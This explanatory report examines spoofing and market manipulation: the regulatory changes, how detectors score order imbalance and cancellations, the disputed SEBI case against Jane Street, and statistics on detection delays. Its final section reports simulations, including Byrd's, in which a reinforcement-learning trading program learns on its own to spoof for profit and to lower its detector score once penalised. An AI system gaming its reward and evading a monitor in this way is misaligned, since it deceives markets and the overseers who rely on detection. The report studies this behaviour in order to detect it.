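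On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed a new arrangement for the CAT (Newsfile, 2026). The SEC would own and run it with money from Congress, while exchanges and brokers would continue to report much the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), expected the transition to last until late 2027.

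### New duties for brokers and exchanges

Before the SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, some brokers let clients send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name, without any checks. The rule requires the broker's own system to block an order before it reaches the exchange if it exceeds a credit limit, has an implausible price or size, or appears to be a duplicate.

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent out millions of unintended orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million the following year in its first case under the rule. Automatic limits are well suited to preventing such accidents but much less useful against layering, because each false order may have a sensible price and fall within the client's credit limit. However, the rule also makes brokers responsible for having adequate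 controls, so the SEC can punish a broker that gives a manipulator access to the market.

European Union rules in force since January 2018 require exchanges to record which person or algorithm decided on each order and which one carried it out. Firms give each algorithm an identity code and must use it consistently. Investigators can therefore separate one program's orders from the rest of a large bank's business and calculate how often the program cancels them. Had these rules applied in 2010, when Sarao told Eurex that he entered all his orders by hand, the exchange could have compared his answer with the codes on his orders. But firms assign the codes themselves, so a dishonest trader could mislabel an order.

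Another EU rule, in force since July 2016, requires brokers and exchanges to look for suspicious orders and report them to the regulator without delay. The previous rule covered only completed transactions, so it did not require a report on a false order that never traded. A suspicious order report gives the regulator a dated record of when the suspicion was first reported, though the public rarely learns of it. The system still relies on employees to report clients who bring in fees. At Hold Brothers, compliance staff had judged trading to be manipulative, but no one told the authorities.

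None of these measures guarantees that anyone will stop a suspected trader quickly. The SEC addressed this separately in 2016 by approving the faster suspension procedure BATS had requested.

### Why Regulation AT failed

The CFTC tried to go further in futures. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to apply automatic limits to orders. Many firms with direct connections to an exchange would have had to register, test their programs and keep copies of the source code. The CFTC and the Justice Department could have inspected that code without a subpoena, which a firm can contest in court.

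The proposal on source code provoked the strongest opposition. Trading firms considered their code a valuable secret and feared that the government might leak it or lose it to hackers. They also objected to paying for three sets of limits when exchanges and brokers already had their own. In November 2016, the CFTC offered a compromise that would have cut the three sets to two and allowed staff to demand code only with a subpoena or the commissioners' approval.

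Critics still considered that too intrusive. One of them, Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo, became acting chairman in January 2017, and the proposal stalled. The CFTC withdrew it in June 2020 and that December adopted three broad principles instead, which require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading but largely let them choose the methods.

Access to source code could have helped prove intent, as Park's evidence did against Coscia, but investigators would first have needed a reason to suspect a particular program. The CFTC improved its ability to identify traders through a separate rule, adopted in 2013, that requires firms to report who owns and controls the most active futures accounts. Its staff had lacked that information after the Flash Crash.

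### How spoofing detectors work

A simple detector compares how often a trader's large and small orders are filled. In the CFTC's case against Brett Falloon, a Colorado futures trader, about 88% of his genuine orders received fills, but only about 2% of the contracts in his false orders traded, according to Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*. But many other traders may also have a large gap between the two rates, as Coscia's 1,189 comparators showed.

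Detectors therefore also measure how much a trader's orders distort the order book. A common measure of imbalance is:

imbalance = (contracts bid for − contracts offered) ÷ (contracts bid for + contracts offered)

The imbalance is zero when bids and offers are equal and −1 when there are only offers. In the invented layering cycle, other traders bid for 1,600 contracts and offered 1,600, so the imbalance was zero. The false orders raised the quantity offered to 3,200 and changed the imbalance to (1,600 − 3,200) ÷ 4,800, or about −0.33. If removing one trader's orders returns the imbalance to zero, those orders caused all of it.

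Timing helps separate spoofers from honest traders who place large orders. Like the tool that ICE used on Coscia, the detector looks for a small trade followed by large cancellations on the other side, and it can also measure how quickly the cancellations followed. A market maker that has just bought 100 contracts normally wants to sell them, so it has little reason to withdraw its offers to sell a moment later. Hundreds of such cancellations would be hard to explain as coincidence, although a single one could be.

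More advanced detectors learn from past cases how much weight to give each measurement. Golmohammadi, Zaiane and Díaz (2014), in *Detecting Stock Market Manipulation using Supervised Learning Algorithms*, tested several methods on shares from manipulation cases that the SEC had pursued in 2003. The best method caught 89% of the manipulated samples and raised false alarms on 17% of the others.

Those error rates would be a serious problem in practice, because most trading is honest. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 samples involve manipulation. The detector would find 89 of them but would also flag 16,983 innocent samples, so only about one alarm in 190 would be correct. If each alarm took 20 minutes to check, analysts would spend about 64 hours for every case they found.

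The study covered share manipulation in general, so its rates may not apply to spoofing, which leaves a more distinctive pattern in the order book. A test on prosecuted cases also cannot show how many unfamiliar schemes a detector would miss, because investigators had already recognized every case in it.

### Jane Street in India

In the largest recent case, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the New York firm Jane Street on 3 July 2025 of using real trades to manipulate Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A detector that looked for cancelled orders would not have found this trading. Jane Street made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years, Fortune (2025) reported. The firm denies manipulating the index, and no tribunal has ruled on whether the trading was manipulative.

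The alleged scheme depended on index options. A put option gains value when the index falls, and a call option gains value when it rises. An option's final value depends on the level of the index on the day the option expires. *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (National Stock Exchange of India, 2025) gives 17 January 2024 as its main example. Trading in Bank Nifty options that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the underlying shares. A firm that could move the share prices could therefore profit in the much larger options market.

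| Time | Alleged trading in shares and futures | Alleged trading in index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 a.m. | Bought a net 43.7 billion rupees' worth, supporting the index | Built a position equivalent to 321 billion rupees that would gain if the index fell |
| 11:49 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | Sold nearly all of it, pushing the index down | Closed part of the position at a profit and let the rest expire |

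The options position was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures. As a rough guide, a 1% fall in the index would have cost Jane Street about 440 million rupees on the shares and futures and earned it about 3.2 billion on the options. SEBI put Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options that day at 7.3 billion rupees and found a similar pattern on 14 other days. It alleged that on three more days Jane Street had traded heavily towards the end of the session to influence the closing level, much as Athena had done in New York.

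Tiwari and Modak report in *Jane Street calls Sebi order 'fundamentally mistaken' over allegations* that the firm called its trading "basic index arbitrage" in a letter to staff. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. If options implied a higher price for the index than the shares did, a trader could buy the shares and take an opposite position in options. That fits the direction of Jane Street's morning trades but does not explain their relative size, since the two sides of a simple arbitrage would be roughly equal. A large extra bet on a falling index is not illegal in itself, so SEBI would need to show that the firm bought the shares to mislead the market or move the index.

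SEBI's evidence on prices is also open to challenge. For each of Jane Street's trades, SEBI calculated the difference between its price and the previous trade's, then added up the differences. Jane Street's morning purchases of ICICI Bank shares totaled +1,653 rupees, while everyone else's trades totaled −1,659 rupees. The share price fell by only about six rupees. A buyer who repeatedly pays the best ask will accumulate a large positive total even if the price drops back after every purchase. The calculation is therefore good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but it does not measure how much the purchases raised the index. The firm's lawyer told the tribunal that shares in the index had risen while Jane Street was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

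Jane Street drew attention to itself by suing another firm, Millennium, over an allegedly stolen trading strategy. In April 2024 the press reported on the lawsuit, and a hearing revealed that the strategy involved India. SEBI began to look into Jane Street's trading that month, and in July it asked the National Stock Exchange to examine the trading for market abuse.

SEBI's order is unusual because it shows when the regulator recognised the problem. On 4 February 2025 a team of SEBI officials concluded that the trading appeared to break the rules. Two days later the exchange sent Jane Street a warning letter on SEBI's instructions. Jane Street says it changed its trading after talks with the exchange, but SEBI alleges that it was still taking very large options positions in May. The response gap, from the press reports of April 2024 to the order of 3 July 2025, was more than fourteen months,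 almost five of them after the officials had reached their conclusion. If SEBI is right that there was manipulation on 17 January 2024, the detection lag was at least a year. If the manipulation began in January 2023, at the start of the period SEBI reviewed, the lag was about twenty-five months.

More data would probably not have shortened that lag by much. The exchange finished a report on Jane Street in November 2024, and SEBI's surveillance department finished another in December. Jane Street says neither found evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, which includes the day SEBI later used as its main example. If Jane Street's account is accurate, two groups examined the trading and did not recognize it as manipulation, and a third group reached the opposite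 conclusion within about two months. Jane Street's lawyer said a complaint had prompted SEBI to set up the third group, and asked to see the complaint.

SEBI also chose the days it studied by ranking trading days by Jane Street's profit, taking the top 30 and narrowing them down mainly to expiry days with suspicious patterns. This was a sensible way to find possible manipulation, but the selected days are weak evidence of how Jane Street traded on ordinary days.

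Madhabi Puri Buch, the former head of SEBI, denied that the regulator had failed. In The Week's *Buch says Jane St probe started during her stint denies regulatory failure* (2025), she pointed to the inquiry SEBI had opened in April 2024 and the warning it had ordered in February 2025.

On 14 July 2025, Jane Street deposited the 48.4 billion rupees that SEBI described as unlawful gains, and a week later SEBI announced that the trading ban would no longer apply, as Kansal (2025) explains in *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap*. By early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India and was still asking for order logs and details of who had traded with it. The Securities Appellate Tribunal heard that request on 21 October and reserved its decision, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating.

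In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies that had allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller shares and profit from options on them. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) likened the case to Jane Street's.

### Other cases since 2020

On 11 August 2025 the SEC settled with a former day trader over spoofing in thinly traded options. He placed false orders in one option and genuine orders in the opposite direction, often on another exchange and sometimes in a neighbouring option on the same share. According to Patomak, prices on different exchanges moved together, so the false orders affected the prices of his genuine trades. Because the scheme crossed several order books, a detector checking one book at a time could have missed it.

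The SEC designed the CAT for this kind of case, and brokers were already starting to report to it when the trading began in September 2020. Even so, the SEC did not announce the settlement until almost five years later, three and a half years after the spoofing stopped. The trader had to pay about $358,000 in all.

Falloon's case took less time. He spoofed share-index futures on CME's exchange from May to December 2022, and the CFTC announced its findings on 9 September 2025. *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (Banares, 2025) reports a $200,000 penalty and a one-year trading ban. The false orders contained about five times as many contracts as the genuine ones.

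Much older misconduct was still surfacing. Nine days later the Justice Department closed an investigation of a large financial institution where two traders had placed more than 1,000 false orders in US government bonds and related futures between 2014 and 2020. Prosecutors declined to charge the firm, which had reported the matter itself. In London, the Upper Tribunal upheld bans and fines in July 2025 for three traders who had spoofed Italian government bond futures in 2016. Prosecutors were also still seeking prison sentences for spoofing, and *Hedge fund founder faces five years in prison for extensive market spoofing* (Appel, 2026) describes one such case.

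The US authorities took a more active approach to cryptocurrency. On 9 October 2024 they announced charges against several firms for selling fake trading volume. The firms' bots allegedly traded with themselves, a practice called wash trading, to make a little-used token appear popular. To catch some of the firms, the FBI had created its own company and token and posed as a client. Suspects explained their services to people they believed were customers, which gave investigators evidence of intent that trading records could not have supplied.

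The founder of one of the firms, Gotbit, described in a published interview how the company faked trading volume for its clients. Aleksei Andriunin gave the interview to the news site CoinDesk in July 2019, and he was arrested more than five years later. Prosecutors charged Gotbit with conduct dating from 2018, and Andriunin later pleaded guilty.

### Whether the delays became shorter

The table gives dates for the cases with a known start date in 2014 or later that became public in 2024 or later. SEBI's allegations are still in dispute.

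| Case | Onset | First flag | Recognition | Stop | Disclosure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond traders | 2014 | Unknown | By September 2025 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until 2020) | September 2025 | The firm's own report |
| Gotbit | 2018 | July 2019 | By October 2024 | October 2024 | October 2024 | Founder's interview, though what prompted the charge is unknown |
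| Options day trader | September 2020 | Unknown | By August 2025 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until February 2022) | August 2025 | Unknown |
| Falloon | May 2022 | Unknown | By September 2025 | Unknown (spoofing lasted until December 2022) | September 2025 | Unknown |
| Jane Street | Between January 2023 and January 2024 | April 2024 | 4 February 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 3 July 2025 | Press reports of its lawsuit |

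Delays appear shorter for schemes that began more recently, partly because a table compiled in 2026 can include a scheme that began in 2023 only if it was detected within about three years. The options trader's case took longer than Trillium's, which predated the CAT. The cases are too few and the kinds of misconduct too different to show whether detection has become faster or slower.

The new records can reduce parts of the delay by saving investigators weeks of collecting data, connecting accounts at different brokers, and letting an exchange check a trader's explanation of how orders were entered. In the layering cases involving US shares, a market-wide search could also have first flagged the trading without a complaint.

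The same records will not help much where officials disagree about whether real trades are manipulative, as they apparently did over Jane Street. The records contain no direct evidence of what a trader intended, and they cannot make a broker drop a profitable client. They also cannot speed up negotiations, hearings and appeals. In the London bond case, the traders placed the orders over two months in the summer of 2016, the regulator issued its decision in 2022, and the tribunal ruled almost three years after that.

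## How long detection took and what exposed the misconduct

Seventeen of the market cases have a known start date and a dated public charge, fine or announcement. The median time from start to disclosure was about five years and three months. The shortest delay was just under two years and the longest almost twelve.

### From onset to disclosure

The seventeen include the three London traders who spoofed Italian government bond futures in the summer of 2016. A little over five years later, Behavox, which sells surveillance software, reported the regulator's accusation in *Traders Warned Over Historic Misconduct As Regulators Vow To Target Spoofing*. Barr (2010), in *Fast-trading firm hit with big fine*, dates the Trillium penalty to 13 September 2010. The Hold Brothers case number in Nasdaq's *Notice of Acceptance of AWC* (2012) begins with 2010, which suggests that FINRA opened its file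 that year.

The rows run from the shortest delay to the longest, counting from the earliest likely onset.

| Case | Onset | First flag | Stop | Disclosure | Onset to disclosure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | August 2011 | By October 2011 | October 2011 | July 2013 | 1 year 11 months | Exchange alerts |
| Jane Street (disputed) | January 2023 to January 2024 | April 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 | Up to 2 years 6 months | Press reports of its lawsuit |
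| Oystacher and 3Red | December 2011 or earlier | Unknown | Unknown | November 2014 | 2 years 11 months | Unknown |
| Falloon | May 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | September 2025 | 3 years 4 months | Unknown |
| Hold Brothers | January 2009 or earlier | Probably by the end of 2010 | Unknown | September 2012 | 3 years 8 months | Unknown |
| Trillium | November 2006 | Probably by the end of 2007 | Unknown | September 2010 | 3 years 10 months | Unknown |
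| Swift Trade | January 2007 | January 2007 | January 2008 | August 2011 | 4 years 8 months | Complaints from other traders |
| Options day trader | September 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | August 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Unknown |
| London bond traders | June 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | Autumn 2021 | About 5 years 3 months | Unknown |
| Athena | June 2009 | Unknown | Unknown | October 2014 | 5 years 4 months | Unknown |
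| Tower | March 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | January 2018 | 5 years 10 months | Unknown |
| Sarao | January 2009 | March 2009 | April 2015 | April 2015 | 6 years 3 months | Outside trader's tip |
| Avalon and Lek | December 2010 | By 2013 | Unknown | March 2017 | 6 years 3 months | Unknown |
| Gotbit | 2018 | July 2019 | October 2024 | October 2024 | Up to 6 years 9 months | Unknown |
| Scotiabank | January 2008 | Before July 2016 | Unknown | September 2018 | 10 years 8 months | The bank's own report |
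| Government bond traders | 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | September 2025 | Up to 11 years 8 months | The firm's own report |
| JPMorgan | 2007 | Before the end of 2016 | Unknown | November 2018 | Up to 11 years 10 months | Unknown |

Most of the schemes had ended well before the public heard of them, so these figures do not show how long the victims kept losing money. Trillium's traders layered orders for three months, and the fine came more than three and a half years after they stopped. Across the seventeen cases, the median time from the last known misconduct to disclosure was between two and three years.

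### Uncertain dates and the choice of cases

Uncertainty about any single date affects the median little. The London bond case is the middle one and its announcement date is only approximate, but the cases on either side of it keep the median between four years and eleven months and five years and four months. Counting Sarao's case from June 2009 instead of January shortens it by five months and leaves the median unchanged. The median also stays the same if Swift Trade's case ends in May 2011, when the FSA decided on the fine, instead of August, when it published the decision. If Jane Street's alleged manipulation began only in January 2024, the shortest delay becomes about a year and a half.

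An undiscovered earlier start would change the median more. Regulators dated the Hold Brothers and Oystacher schemes from the earliest misconduct they had found, which may not have been the first. If both schemes had begun three years earlier, the median would rise to five years and ten months. Leaving out the three cases of more than ten years would reduce it to about four years and nine months. The result is therefore best read as roughly five years in the cases that became public.

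The table gives no support to the idea that automated misconduct stays hidden for longer, or for less time, than manual misconduct.

| How the traders placed their orders | Cases | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| By program | Athena, Coscia, Gotbit, Sarao | About 5 years 10 months | 6 years 9 months |
| Mainly by hand | Avalon and Lek, Hold Brothers, JPMorgan, Oystacher, Scotiabank, Swift Trade, Tower, Trillium | About 5 years 3 months | 11 years 10 months |
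| Unclear | Falloon, government bond traders, Jane Street, London bond traders, options day trader | 4 years 11 months | 11 years 8 months |

Oystacher entered his orders with a mouse, but software cancelled them automatically. Moving him to the automated group changes the medians to five years and four months for automated trading and five years and ten months for manual trading, which reverses which group has the longer median. Because the difference depends on how this one borderline case is classified, it isn't worth explaining.

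### What the known cases leave out

The seventeen cases are not a random sample of misconduct. They exclude schemes that nobody has noticed, schemes that someone noticed but no authority made public, and recent schemes that were not exposed unusually fast. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, searched North American enforcement records up to the start of 2009, but the latest manipulation in their sample dated from 2005. Manipulation presumably continued after that, and they attributed the gap to the time it takes to bring a case.

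Time limits on prosecution remove old cases, and an invented example shows how badly this can distort an average. Suppose a scheme has the same chance of coming to light in every month, however long it has already lasted, and that the average wait is six years. (Statisticians call this an exponential distribution.) Suppose also that the authorities cannot charge anything more than five years after it began, and that only charged cases become public. The share of schemes that surface is:

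1 − e^(−5/6) ≈ 0.565, or about 57%

The other 43.5% remain hidden at the five-year mark. Because their chance of discovery never changes, they would have to wait another six years on average, or eleven in total. The overall average is six years, so the average for the cases that surface must be:

(6 − 0.435 × 11) ÷ 0.565 ≈ 2.2 years

Someone who studied only the public cases would conclude that detection takes about two years, when it really takes six. A larger sample would not help, because the missing cases would still be missing. Nor does the visible average reveal how large the error is:

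| True average wait | Share that surfaces within five years | Average wait among those that surface |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 81% | 1.8 years |
| 6 years | 57% | 2.2 years |
| 12 years | 34% | 2.3 years |

When the true wait for detection doubles from six years to twelve, the visible average rises by only about two months. The main change is that more cases disappear from view, and an outsider cannot count them.

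Nine of the seventeen real cases took more than five years from onset to disclosure, which would be impossible in the invented example. US time limits generally run from each unlawful act, so a continuing scheme keeps producing conduct recent enough to charge. Every US charge or fine in the table came within five years of the last known misconduct. Athena's came four years and ten months after its trading ended.

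The limits therefore mainly exclude short schemes that ended long ago. A trader who spoofed for two months in 2012 and then stopped became much harder to charge after 2017, but one who continued until 2016 could still be charged for years longer. As a result, the public record probably contains too large a share of long-running schemes, which would make the typical delay look longer than it was. Old and undetected cases are also missing, which makes the delay look shorter, and the record doesn't show which effect is stronger.

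UK law allows regulators more time to detect misconduct. A lawyer told Behavox that market abuse offences had no time limit, and that the limit for individuals who breached the regulator's standards of conduct was six years, starting when the regulator knew of the misconduct or could reasonably have inferred it. That starting point is close to the one the US Supreme Court refused to adopt in *Gabelli*.

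### Estimates of the hidden share

Economists have tried to estimate how much misconduct the public record omits, though not for spoofing. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied the manipulation of closing prices, the offence for which the SEC charged Athena. They collected 184 prosecuted instances, each involving one stock on one day, from eight legal cases on four US and Canadian exchanges. They compared these with about 1.25 million other combinations of stock and day.

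Their method jointly estimates what makes manipulation likely and what makes the authorities likely to catch and prosecute it. They explain the logic with an imaginary group of 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low. Each half contains ten manipulators, and only the manipulators are willing to take large risks. The authorities catch nine of the manipulators with low IQs but only one with a high IQ. Counting only the people caught would give ten manipulators instead of 20 and suggest that people with high IQs rarely manipulate.

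Among people with low IQs, however, nine of the ten risk-takers turned out to be manipulators. If the same 90% rate applies to the ten risk-takers with high IQs, about nine of them are manipulators too. The corrected total is 18, much closer to the true 20.

In the real study, the equivalent of risk-taking was facts about the share and the date, such as how many analysts followed the company and whether it was the end of a quarter. The equivalent of IQ included unusual price moves that reversed by the next morning, because such moves make detection more likely but happen only after the manipulator has decided to act.

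Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated that traders had manipulated about 1.1% of closing prices, and that for each instance that led to a prosecution, another 308 to 326 did not.

That does not mean that more than 99% of manipulators escaped. The eight legal cases contained an average of 23 instances each, and prosecutors may include only the days they can prove. A manipulator who acted on 300 days and faced charges over one of them would contribute 299 unprosecuted instances. The estimate also treats detection and prosecution as a single step, so it counts manipulation as hidden even if regulators detected it but did not prosecute. Regulators told the economists that they did not prosecute a significant part of the manipulation they detected, often for lack of evidence of intent, and sometimes only warned the trader.

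The figure also depends heavily on the model. *The determinants and frequency of closing price manipulation and its detection*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, estimated that 1.8% to 3.6% of closing prices were manipulated. The finding that most instances led to no prosecution is much more reliable than the exact ratio.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) relied on a sudden increase in scrutiny instead of a statistical model of who cheats. It looked at the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the 2001 scandal at the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed US companies had used the firm. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old problems, as did journalists and investors betting on a fall in the share price.

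The economists counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light afterwards. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supported. If so, any difference in the rate of exposed frauds came from the extra scrutiny. For example, frauds might have emerged at 6% of former Andersen clients but only 2% of other companies. If the scrutiny had found every fraud, ordinary detection would have caught 2 out of 6, or one-third. The scrutiny probably missed some, so one-third is an upper limit.

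The real ratio varied with the definition of fraud:

| Measure | Share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud | 47% |
| Cases in which the SEC took accounting enforcement action | 52% |

Dyck, Morse and Zingales's best estimate was that 33% of fraud was detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Their draft from nine years earlier (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014) had put the share at one-quarter. They also estimated that 10% of large listed US companies committed securities fraud in an average year. All of this was alleged fraud, since the companies settled before any court could rule on intent.

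Neither study shows what share of spoofing goes undetected. One counts days of trading and the other counts companies, and a misleading annual report leaves very different evidence from a false order. Yet both imply that the public cases are a minority. If only a third of frauds ever come to light, more than half have no detection date, so fraud as a whole has no median detection delay. The figure of roughly five years covers only schemes that were detected.

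### Who exposed the cases

The record shows what led to exposure in only six of the seventeen cases.

| Source | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own report | 2 | Scotiabank, government bond traders |
| Complaints from other traders | 1 | Swift Trade |
| Tip from an outside analyst | 1 | Sarao |
| Exchange alerts | 1 | Coscia |
| Press reports | 1 | Jane Street |
| Regulator's own data search | 0 | None known |
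| Unknown | 11 | All others |

Some of these labels simplify what happened. Traders at other firms had noticed Coscia's orders, and one of them may have complained before the exchange ran its search. CME had questioned Sarao years before the tip. In criticising the case against Swift Trade, its former holding company told the FSA that the allegations were "based fundamentally on the complaints of two high-frequency algorithmic trading firms".

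The zero for regulators' data searches needs particular caution, because agencies rarely explain how they found a case. The CFTC's staff had begun to search order data for spoofers by 2018, and some of the eleven unexplained cases may well have started that way. Searches have worked for other offences. The SEC's *Selected Division of Enforcement Accomplishments* (2020) credits a specialist data team with detecting many of the agency's insider trading cases over four years. Insider trading is an easier target because analysts can look for people who made well-timed trades just before a dated company announcement, whereas a spoofing search has no such starting point.

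Detection in the six explained cases resembles what researchers have found in corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in detecting them than the SEC, auditors and investors did. People were more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive money for it. Concern for their reputation had little effect, except on journalists covering large cases.

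The evidence of an accounting fraud is usually inside the company, so employees have a great advantage in detecting it. A spoofer, however, has to show false orders to other traders to deceive them, so outsiders can see the evidence. GSA, UBS and the trader who reported Sarao all worked from what the market displayed, without inside help.

Insiders at JPMorgan, Scotiabank and Hold Brothers had seen warning signs, but there is no record of an employee reporting them directly to a regulator. US agencies protect whistleblowers' identities, so some of the unexplained cases may have begun with a confidential tip.

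### Rewards for reporting

The trader who reported Sarao could receive a reward. According to City AM's *Why the “flash crash” whistleblower is in line for millions*, the CFTC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects if the case brings in at least $1 million. Sarao owed the authorities $38.6 million in all, which would imply a reward of $3.9 million to $11.6 million if the agency collected the full amount. But Sarao had lost most of his fortune. An analyst who spends hundreds of hours on such a case takes the risk that the culprit cannot pay.

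UK regulators chose not to offer comparable rewards. According to City AM, they said payments were unlikely to improve the quality of the information they received.

The CFTC programme has paid out large sums, but irregularly. Phillips & Cohen's *CFTC’s Whistleblower Program has Collected over $3.2 Billion since 2014* counts 55 award orders worth more than $390 million since the first award. Schmitt (2026), in *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*, reports that the agency awarded $42 million to 12 people in the 2024 financial year, but only $4.6 million in total the following year. The number of tips, complaints and referrals barely changed, falling by 47 to 1,697.

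Both accounts come from supporters of whistleblowers. Phillips & Cohen is a law firm that represents them, and Schmitt wrote for an advocacy site. The decline does not show that tips had become less useful, because an award comes after a case ends and may relate to a tip from many years earlier. The agency receives far more reports than it rewards. Someone has to read nearly 1,700 submissions a year to find the few that lead to large cases, much as an analyst sorts through surveillance alerts.

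The SEC runs a larger programme. Its *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report* records awards of more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 financial year. None of these totals separates spoofing from other offences, so they cannot show how many spoofers the rewards have exposed. Sarao's case proves that a reward programme can attract the kind of outside analysis that an exchange failed to do itself, but not how often this happens.

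### Delay before and after the first flag

In the five cases with usable dates for both the first flag and the end of the misconduct, most of the delay came after someone had noticed a suspicious sign.

| Case | Onset to first flag | First flag to stop | Stop to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | Ten weeks at most | Ten weeks at most | 1 year 9 months |
| Swift Trade | Less than a month | About a year | 3 years 8 months |
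| Jane Street | 3 to 15 months | More than 14 months | None |
| Gotbit | 7 to 18 months | 5 years 3 months | None |
| Sarao | 2 months | 6 years 1 month | None |

Coscia's programs ran for only ten weeks, so the two limits in his row cover the same period. The median response gap is about fourteen months, for Jane Street, and the gaps range from ten weeks or less to about six years. Gotbit is the most doubtful entry, because nobody knows whether any official read the founder's interview when it appeared. Without Gotbit, the median falls to about thirteen months. Avalon's traders were still layering at least two years and eight months after the first questions, but the date they were stopped is unknown.

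Jane Street's alleged manipulation may have gone unnoticed for up to half the time between its start and its disclosure. In the other four cases the share was less than a quarter, even if only the March 2010 alert counts as the first flag for Sarao. File numbers suggest that a long delay also followed detection in two older cases. If FINRA opened its Trillium file in 2007, at least two years and eight months of the delay came after that. For Hold Brothers, the same reasoning gives at least about twenty months.

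These cases may not be typical. A first flag usually becomes public because someone complained early and later testified, or because a lawsuit produced old letters. Cases that nobody noticed for years would leave no such documents, and the table marks them "Unknown". At Hold Brothers, FINRA found that the firm had neither detected nor investigated numerous signs of suspicious trading, so some of the early delay there happened because the firm failed to look. For schemes that have never come to light, we can't know whether nobody noticed or somebody noticed and did nothing.

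After the trading stopped, Swift Trade's case went through several stages that better surveillance could not have shortened. The FSA's preliminary report took almost 22 months. According to the Upper Tribunal, the firm replied in February 2010, the investigators revised their report by July, and the FSA issued a formal warning in October, about six months before its decision.

Simple cases could also take years. The week before Sarao's arrest, CME fined a gold futures trader $25,000 for exceeding trading limits during one week in September 2009, Gulf News reported. Checking a position against a limit takes simple arithmetic and no judgement about intent, yet the fine came more than five and a half years later.

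Authorities can move faster when the misconduct happens in public. The SEC charged Tesla's chief executive seven weeks after a misleading tweet, and charged the Chinese company Luckin Coffee less than nine months after its fraud was revealed. The SEC chose these examples to advertise its speed, but they suggest that lawyers do not always need years once the facts are plain and the case has priority.

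A late charge did not always mean prolonged harm, because some traders, such as Coscia, had stopped long before they were charged. In Sarao's case, however, the delay that harmed the people on the other side of his trades was the time between CME's first question and the day he lost access.

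## Trading programs that learn to manipulate

In the enforcement cases, people chose the deceptive tactic even when a program carried it out. A program can also learn such a tactic by trial and error. In one simulated market, a program rewarded only for profit began spoofing without being told to. If this happened in a real market, the exchange would have a record of the orders, but investigators might find no e-mail or programmer to explain them. So far, the evidence that programs can teach themselves to manipulate comes from simulations.

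### How a reward for profit can produce spoofing

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, largely at random at first, and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. It then favours the actions that led to higher total reward. For a trading program, the reward is usually profit.

In Q-learning, a common version, the program stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. It corrects the estimate after every step. Leaving out a small discount for later rewards, the correction is:

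new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

In an invented example, the learning rate is one-half and every estimate starts at zero. The program owns some shares and happens to place a large bid just below the best bid. This bid earns the program nothing, but other traders take it as a sign of demand and push up the price. The program then sells its shares by chance for a $40 profit, so its estimate for selling in that situation rises to $20.

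The next time it places such a bid and the price rises, it reaches a situation with an estimated value of $20. The estimate for placing the bid rises from zero to $10, although the bid itself earned nothing. With repetition, both estimates approach $40, and the program places the bid whenever it owns shares. If someone fills the bid, the program may be left with shares it can sell only at a loss, so it also learns to cancel the bid. The program has now learned to spoof through a calculation that doesn't refer to deception.

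### Byrd's simulated spoofer

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, the computer scientist David Byrd (2022) put a program of this kind in a simulated stock market with ten fast programs that predicted prices from the balance of bids and offers, and 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations. The learning program could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, sell, cancel its orders, replace them or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed position, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange.

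Byrd also built a detector from 2.6 million sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, about 3% of which came from a spoofing program he had written. The detector scored each sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing).

| Program | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Learner that could only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
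| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same learner, with smaller rewards for suspicious trading | $19,987 | 0.072 |
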